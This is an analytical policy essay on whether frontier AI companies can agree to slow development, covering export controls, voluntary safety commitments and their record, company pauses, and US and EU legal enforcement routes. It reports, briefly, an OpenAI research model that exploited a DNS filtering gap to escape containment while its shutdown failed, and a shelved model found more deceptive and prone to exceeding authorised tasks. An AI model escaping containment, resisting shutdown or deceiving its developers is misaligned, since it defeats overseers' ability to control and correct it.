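Chinese companies got round these restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times, for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad entirely.

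Enforcement of export controls is imperfect. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The controls also don't affect models that Chinese companies have already published. Still, export control is the only one of these measures with the force of law, and it can give an American agreement more time by slowing the outsiders that the signatories fear most.

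### How long could America wait for China?

Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if a leader stops, the follower may take longer to catch up than the lead suggests. A follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, for example through published research, so it slows down as it gets closer and has less to learn. In the paper's illustrative case, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

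The leader's advantage depends heavily on chips. A follower with as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. Export controls and securing model weights therefore help a domestic slowdown more than their effect on the present gap suggests, although they may also make China less willing to negotiate.

If both countries pause, they can in theory wait much longer, because the gap between them stays fixed. But the agreement becomes easier to break over time. Each side keeps adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster if it started later. Gan calculates that the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors would have to work faster and faster, and with the paper's assumed costs and benefits, the cost of monitoring would exceed the gains from cooperating after about 19 months. Halving that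 cost extends the period to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

In this model, a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme in time is enough, at the outset, to make cheating unprofitable, so inspectors can deter violations without catching every one. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use its temporary advantage. If all that matters is who completes the most advanced system first, the leader in this example would still win after restarting, and the follower would have less reason to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the related question of which kind of agreement would make defecting increase a country's chance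 of winning the least. An agreement that let each side restart as soon as it detected cheating would do well by this standard if detection was quick.

Talks between the United States and China have not come close to such terms. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written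 statement released after the talks contained this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

None of these announcements limits training or computing, or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. American companies that agreed to slow down at the end of 2026 would therefore have to assume that Chinese developers would continue at full speed. They could allow for this by limiting the first slowdown to a few months and extending it only if the best Chinese models had not come too close to their own. A short term would also make cheating less worthwhile if the signatories kept the time needed to detect it much shorter than the term. But as the last term neared its end, the companies would have no future cooperation left to lose, so each would have good reason to speed up again a little before the others.

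## How AI companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments

The leading AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, some jointly to governments and others in their own safety frameworks. In a few cases they promised to stop work on a model under certain conditions, as a pacing agreement would require.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

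The signatories promised to test their models with outside help, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could do, study the risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change. None of these eight promises required a company to withhold a model that did badly in testing. According to the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

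Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. A company scored a point if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

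The average score was 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The table shows some of the best and worst results, with a judgement of how much a pacing agreement would depend on each item.

| What the companies promised | Average score | Importance for a pacing agreement |
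|---|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% | Moderate |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% | Low |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | None |
| Share information with other companies | 56% | **High** |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Low |
| Protect model weights | 17% | **High** |
| Share information with government | 12.5% | **High** |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 12.5% | **High** |

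The companies did best on commitments that required little of them or helped them sell their products. Every company describes what its models can do, because customers want to know. Every company also belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute, which was enough to earn the point for joining a forum. The high score for marking AI-generated content is partly due to the scoring method, which gave full marks to companies that made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

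Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in one passage of the results, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Only two companies, Google and Inflection, showed that they had given their safety teams real resources or authority. The signatories of the September accord again promised to empower internal teams.

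These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could have excellent security and say nothing about it, perhaps because describing it would help thieves. The researchers could also give a company more credit than it deserved, because they awarded points for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against the same commitment. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

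The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%. The researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the promises better, which seems likely. If so, even the best scores partly reflect things the companies would have done without signing.

For a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories about their commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and reporting publicly. Her findings broadly match the scores, even though she relied on the companies' private answers rather than their published documents. Neither the White House nor the companies had set up any way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders had to do it afterwards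 with whatever information they could find.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

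As written, this was much closer to a licence condition than anything in the White House text. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had reached them, so it could keep its promise by setting a threshold high or raising it later.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks at the time of the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris meeting. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but published it in August 2025, about three months late.

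METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. Inflection, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu are among those missing. Nine of the 12 policies contain capability thresholds, which were the main point of the exercise. Eleven include measures to protect model weights, whereas most companies had disclosed nothing to support their White House promise to do so. This may reflect real improvement, but a policy only describes what a company intends to do.

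Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until some weeks later. In an open letter, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them. The dispute was hard to resolve because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model and nobody had the authority to interpret them.

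Outside experts gave eight companies fairly low grades in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The best overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over very advanced AI. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not neutral, and the grades cover much more than the Seoul commitments. But they suggest that publishing a framework on time is weak evidence that the framework is good.

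Newer frameworks are also weaker evidence of voluntary compliance, because the law now requires companies to publish some of this material. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

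Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while the others carried on, the world could become less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace. This is the collective action problem again, and the reasoning is sound but incomplete. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 its models were far more capable, so a pause had become a real possibility and would have hurt the company much more.

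Defenders of the change argue that outsiders misunderstood the original promise. They say such commitments were never meant to be absolute, and that their main purpose was to develop safety practices that legislators could later make compulsory. The early policies contained escape clauses, which supports this reading. Even so, when a company promises to pause under certain conditions, people can reasonably expect it to do so.

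Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made the related argument that the companies had stalled regulation for years and so helped create the race they now gave as a reason for relaxing their rules. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he told Axios, "the race dynamic might not have escalated" (quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*). His argument is less fair to Anthropic than to some of its rivals, since Anthropic has supported several transparency laws, but none of those laws would have required anyone to pause.

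The new policy relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic has met at least one of these goals early. In February it promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026. The company had only moderate confidence beforehand that it would succeed, but the goal was still much easier to meet than a promise to pause, because better testing protects Anthropic's products and doesn't require it to give any up.

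Anthropic keeps changing the policy. It lists four further versions up to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the February rewrite. It publishes a marked-up copy with each one, so readers can find every change. But in 2025 a critic pointed out that the company had altered an early promise about its next level of safeguards without highlighting this in its summary of the policy's history. Frequent revision is reasonable when the science is moving so fast, but a promise that Anthropic can rewrite by itself every month or two gives little assurance to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

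### If a rival is less careful

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

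Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The same OpenAI update also made it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation, which had been compulsory. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had already included a similar provision about rivals in a footnote.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a competitor has already published a model that helps people write computer viruses, OpenAI would lose customers by keeping its own equally capable model off the market, and the public would be hardly any safer. But the argument assumes that OpenAI's model would add little to the danger, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could also give all of them grounds to relax their commitments.

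A threat to stop complying can deter other signatories, but OpenAI's clause does little to deter rivals, because the company that triggers it may never have promised anything and may be pleased to see OpenAI lower its standards. Signatories to a pacing agreement would still want some protection against outsiders. They could let an auditor decide whether an outsider's release had made a safeguard pointless and, if so, relax only that safeguard.

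### A threshold that Anthropic met in November

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's position on this threshold changed over a few days in November. Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

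As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. But METR thought the threshold might have been relevant much earlier. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold.

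If METR is right, Anthropic was nearly four months late in recognising this. That could have happened without bad faith, because the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and the company was the first to choose between them. A delay that long could break an agreement if the companies thought the race might soon end. A pacing agreement triggered by this threshold would therefore need an outside evaluator to decide whether it had been reached.

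Since the February revision, meeting the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a unilateral pause. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run anyway. The revision means that other companies can't count on Anthropic to stop, though the delay shows that it still might.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI provided the best example so far of a company acting on a capability threshold it had set itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level for cyberattacks.

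OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers tried smaller ones, and that a significant number of other projects involving Astra and cyber capabilities were waiting to move into more secure systems. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns.

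OpenAI reported that the measures were very expensive and delayed its frontier research. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI had only preliminary signs that Astra had reached the Critical level, and could easily have waited for firmer evidence. But it announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. It said that much of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching thresholds that had been hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the changes it described made the safeguards stricter, though OpenAI, like Anthropic in February, was changing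 its rules at about the time they had begun to matter.

A second pause followed in September. On the 20th, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and got out of its restricted training environment. Its shutdown mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the main change that followed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system, in place by November, that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

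On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

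| What the company held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, ending by 18 August | Stronger security and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet |
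| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a successor released in mid-November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Security of weights and alignment |

These cases suggest that AI companies can show restraint despite commercial pressure. OpenAI paused in August even though nobody outside the company could have forced it to and a competitor might have gained from every week of delay. Its staff may have influenced the decision. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

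But the pauses were short. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by mid-September, so the August decision can't have delayed it by much more than five weeks. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Freedman said the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She described pacing as labs giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than as a fixed delay. That is a sensible aim, but without a fixed delay or an outside judge, nobody else can tell whether the company has taken enough time.

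The August pause was also uncoordinated. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)). Anthropic may well have been right about its own models. But under an agreement like the one Alaga and Schuett proposed, Anthropic would have had to run the same test after OpenAI's result and pause similar work if necessary.

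### Did the September calls change anything?

Product releases alone would suggest that the September calls to slow down had no effect. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2.

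However, release dates are a poor measure of how fast companies are training. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so companies probably did much of the work on the models released in October and November before Amodei published his first essay. A company that stopped all training on 12 September could still have released a new model in November. A new version number also may not mean a new pretraining run, since a company can improve an existing model with more reinforcement learning or make a cheaper version of it.

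Releases and training can even move in opposite directions. A company that pauses a large training run can use the chips to serve customers and its engineers to finish other models, so it may release more for a while. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without promising to stop work on a successor. Someone counting releases would wrongly conclude that the first company had sped up and OpenAI had slowed down.

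The estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better measure, but it comes too early to settle the question. Most of the acceleration METR found had happened before September, so the estimate shows how fast Anthropic was going when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, not how the company responded afterwards.

The clearest response is Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the delay was not a reaction to any incident, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pause in September. One reader, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That may matter more than the delay, because those researchers would otherwise have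 been making the next model more capable.

If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, then even a six-week delay that stopped all progress, which this one did not, would leave it making as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it once made in 92. Over the year, it would still progress much faster than it did before the acceleration began.

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. It announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought that better security was worth a six-week delay, or that six weeks would make no difference to revenue. One day's rise isn't enough to tell which, but it does suggest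 that a short delay is less dangerous to a public company than executives sometimes imply.

Amodei has a more hopeful account of how such steps spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On the day Amodei proposed outside evaluators, Altman promised to admit them, which fits this account, although public attention rather than recruitment prompted the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's lead encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best practices so far are woefully inadequate.

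The record since September supports Amodei more on evaluators, which are a fairly small burden for a company, than on training. OpenAI's first pause came before his essay and its second followed an escape, so neither is good evidence that the essay persuaded anybody to slow down. Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have announced a comparable delay. An outsider would need the start date and size of each company's largest training runs before and after September to tell whether they have slowed down, and the companies do not routinely publish either.

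## Ways to give a voluntary promise legal force

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nobody had an obvious legal right to hold the company to the original wording. A company can usually change a published policy if it does so openly. It takes a greater legal risk if it leaves the promise on its website and secretly breaks it.

Suppose Company A has announced that it will not start a training run above a certain size until outside evaluators have cleared its previous model. It then secretly starts one without that clearance. Existing US law offers four main ways to hold the company accountable.

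| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | What they can win | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The FTC, state attorneys general, some customers | A claim likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them | Court orders, refunds, penalties | Many customers don't choose a model for how its developer trains the next one |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors | A false statement that matters to investors, and usually intent and a loss | Damages, penalties | Cheating may raise the share price |
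| Contract | The other party | A definite promise and a breach | Compensation, sometimes an order to stop | **Few such contracts exist** |
| Negligence | People harmed by the model | Carelessness that caused their injury | Compensation | Nobody can sue for damages until the harm has happened |

Company A's lawyers can weaken most of these claims in advance by choosing a softer verb, such as "intend" or "aim". The September signatories used "aim" for their first board reviews.

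### Customers and investors

To win a deception case, the FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect what they bought. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A bank that chose Company A for its caution might have been misled in this sense, but someone who uses the chatbot for recipes probably wasn't.

Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has often been unable to recover money for a first offence, so a case may end with only an order restricting the company's future conduct. Violating that order is much more expensive. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. An FTC order could therefore make Company A's voluntary promise binding, but only after the company had broken the promise once.

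State laws on deception are often broader. In 1998 a Californian, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held in 2002 that these statements could count as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less than political speech. Nike settled for $1.5 million. The case suggests that a company can be liable for what it tells the public about how it makes a product, as well as about the product itself. In 2004, however, California's voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property, and Kasky had not lost any money.

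If Company A had written that it "aims" to wait for the evaluators, the statement would be false only if the company had no such aim. A regulator would need internal emails to prove that.

Investors may have a stronger claim, because a company's attitude to safety can affect its value. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company knew it was false. Anthropic discussed one of its safety thresholds in its share prospectus, so it had good reason to describe its position carefully. In most other cases, investors must show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless.

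Courts often dismiss lawsuits over general ethical promises. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the chief executive's violation of the company's code of ethics, because the code described aspirations rather than facts. A 1995 statute also protects many forecasts and statements of plans if the company adds meaningful warnings, although not in an initial public offering. With such warnings, it would probably protect a statement like "We intend to delay our next training run."

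Specific claims about safety are riskier for a company than general ones. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, had assured investors that its dams were stable. One of them collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had misled investors about the dam's safety, and the company paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023.

A further difficulty is that Company A's investors, unlike Vale's, may have no loss to claim, because the share price may go up if the secret run produces a better model. The SEC can act without proving a loss, but securities law exists to protect investors, who in this case may have gained from the run.

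### Contracts

To enforce a contract, the other party only has to show what the company promised and that it broke the promise, not what customers or investors believed. However, if the company promised only to "aim to" do something, a court may find the promise too vague to enforce.

OpenAI has already made a written commitment of this kind to a government. California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's October 2025 restructuring in return for several undertakings, including one to keep a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. This undertaking gives the state a much better basis for a lawsuit than a blog post would, although it concerns release rather than training.

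Federal purchasing contracts could cover training as well. If a contract made payment depend on Company A staying within its limit, and the company knowingly claimed payment after breaking it, the government could recover three times its loss under the False Claims Act. Employees can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies. But the government would have to put the limit in the contract, and its case would be weaker if it had known about the breach and kept paying. An administration that can threaten export controls may also see no need for such contract terms.

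An auditor's contract can guarantee access to the company's records. But if the company denies that access, the auditor loses little more than a fee, so it has little to sue for. The contract would work better if it also gave a public body the right to enforce it.

An insurer has money at stake and can refuse to pay if a customer breaks the terms of its policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had misstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. An AI company's coverage could similarly depend on whether the company follows its safety framework. The threat of losing coverage is weak against a company rich enough to go without insurance, and no insurer could cover the worst accidents.

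The other signatories are the obvious people to enforce a pacing agreement, if antitrust law lets them make a binding contract. They would struggle to prove how much money they had lost because Company A trained a model too early. They could agree on a sum in advance, but American courts enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. In the earlier example with a six-month detection lag, deterring cheating took a penalty of more than nine months' profit, which a judge might well strike down as a punishment. It may be safer for each signatory to pay into a common fund and earn the money back month by month while it complies, although a court could still treat this as a penalty. A signatory could also ask a judge to order Company A to stop the training run, which would be more useful than money if the case moved quickly enough.

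### Negligence can reach companies that never signed

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and the failure injures somebody. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the industry do. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments can therefore acquire legal force without a new statute. Once most leading developers have adopted a precaution and experts support it, a company that skips it will have trouble defending itself.

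Unlike the other three routes, negligence law can apply to a developer that never promised anything. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let outside evaluators examine their models before using them internally, a jury could hold a fourth developer to that practice.

A court can still hold a company liable when it follows industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and most tug owners did not supply radios. The appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI companies therefore can't be sure of escaping liability by agreeing on a low standard.

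Careful wording also protects a company less here, because the court asks what a prudent developer would have done, not only what the company promised. But a company's policy can be evidence that it knew about a danger and how to reduce it, so lawyers may advise it to promise less.

The main problem is that a negligence claim arises only after someone is harmed, so nobody could bring one over a secret training run that hurt no one. Even after an accident, the victims would have to show that waiting for the evaluators would have prevented it, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. A company also has no more to lose in court from a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over than from an accident that would bankrupt it once.

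### Laws that make companies follow their own rules

A more direct method is for legislators to require a company to publish a safety framework and penalise it for not complying. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied this method to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models.

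New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

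| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Training compute covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>25</sup>, or by designation |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
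| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, and a new state office for some filings | European Commission |
| Can it stop a training run? | **No** | **No** | Doubtful before the model is on the market |

The American penalties are tiny for these companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. Three percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be nearly $1 billion. California lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis prepared for the Legislature. They also exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the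 framework, so a company that honestly but wrongly believed it was complying could still be penalized for the breach.

#### What California can enforce

The first dispute under SB 53 arose within weeks. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving or sabotaging its developers once it reached a "high" level of cyber capability. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated high. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

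The law thus gives a company an incentive to write an unclear or undemanding framework. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the duty is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. In September the group made a second complaint, alleging that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This case looks easier to prove, because it depends on whether the assessments are on the company's website.

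SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This seems to be because the statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto its stricter predecessor, SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

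The attorney general can still investigate. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September as part of a formal investigation that includes the break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A statute has an advantage over a voluntary accord here, because OpenAI can't simply decline to answer. The office has also been hiring AI specialists, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The office does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 yet.

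#### Could these laws enforce a pause?

None of the American laws limits training, but SB 53 could give legal force to a limit that a company sets for itself. If Company A put its training promise in its framework, the secret run would violate the law, and the attorney general could sue without showing that a customer was misled or anyone was injured. Signatories to a pacing agreement could each write the same trigger into their frameworks. This is probably the easiest current way to attach a public penalty to such an agreement, though it would not give the signatories antitrust immunity.

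The weakness is that a company can amend its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic amended its framework in February. A framework could require the company to give six months' notice before weakening it. A company that ignored the notice period would then arguably be violating its own framework, though nobody has tested this in court.

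The terms of the European code go further. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. The Commission can question their judgement, and can restrict or recall a model already on the market. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might not be able to stop a company from training a model it keeps for internal use.

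Illinois has enacted a third state law, which requires independent third-party evaluation. CSIS found that legislators removed similar requirements from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before finalizing them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three states may set a national standard in practice, because companies will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

### Licensed private overseers

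Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has since joined OpenAI, would rather reward companies for accepting oversight than fine them for breaking their own rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to its audits at least once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

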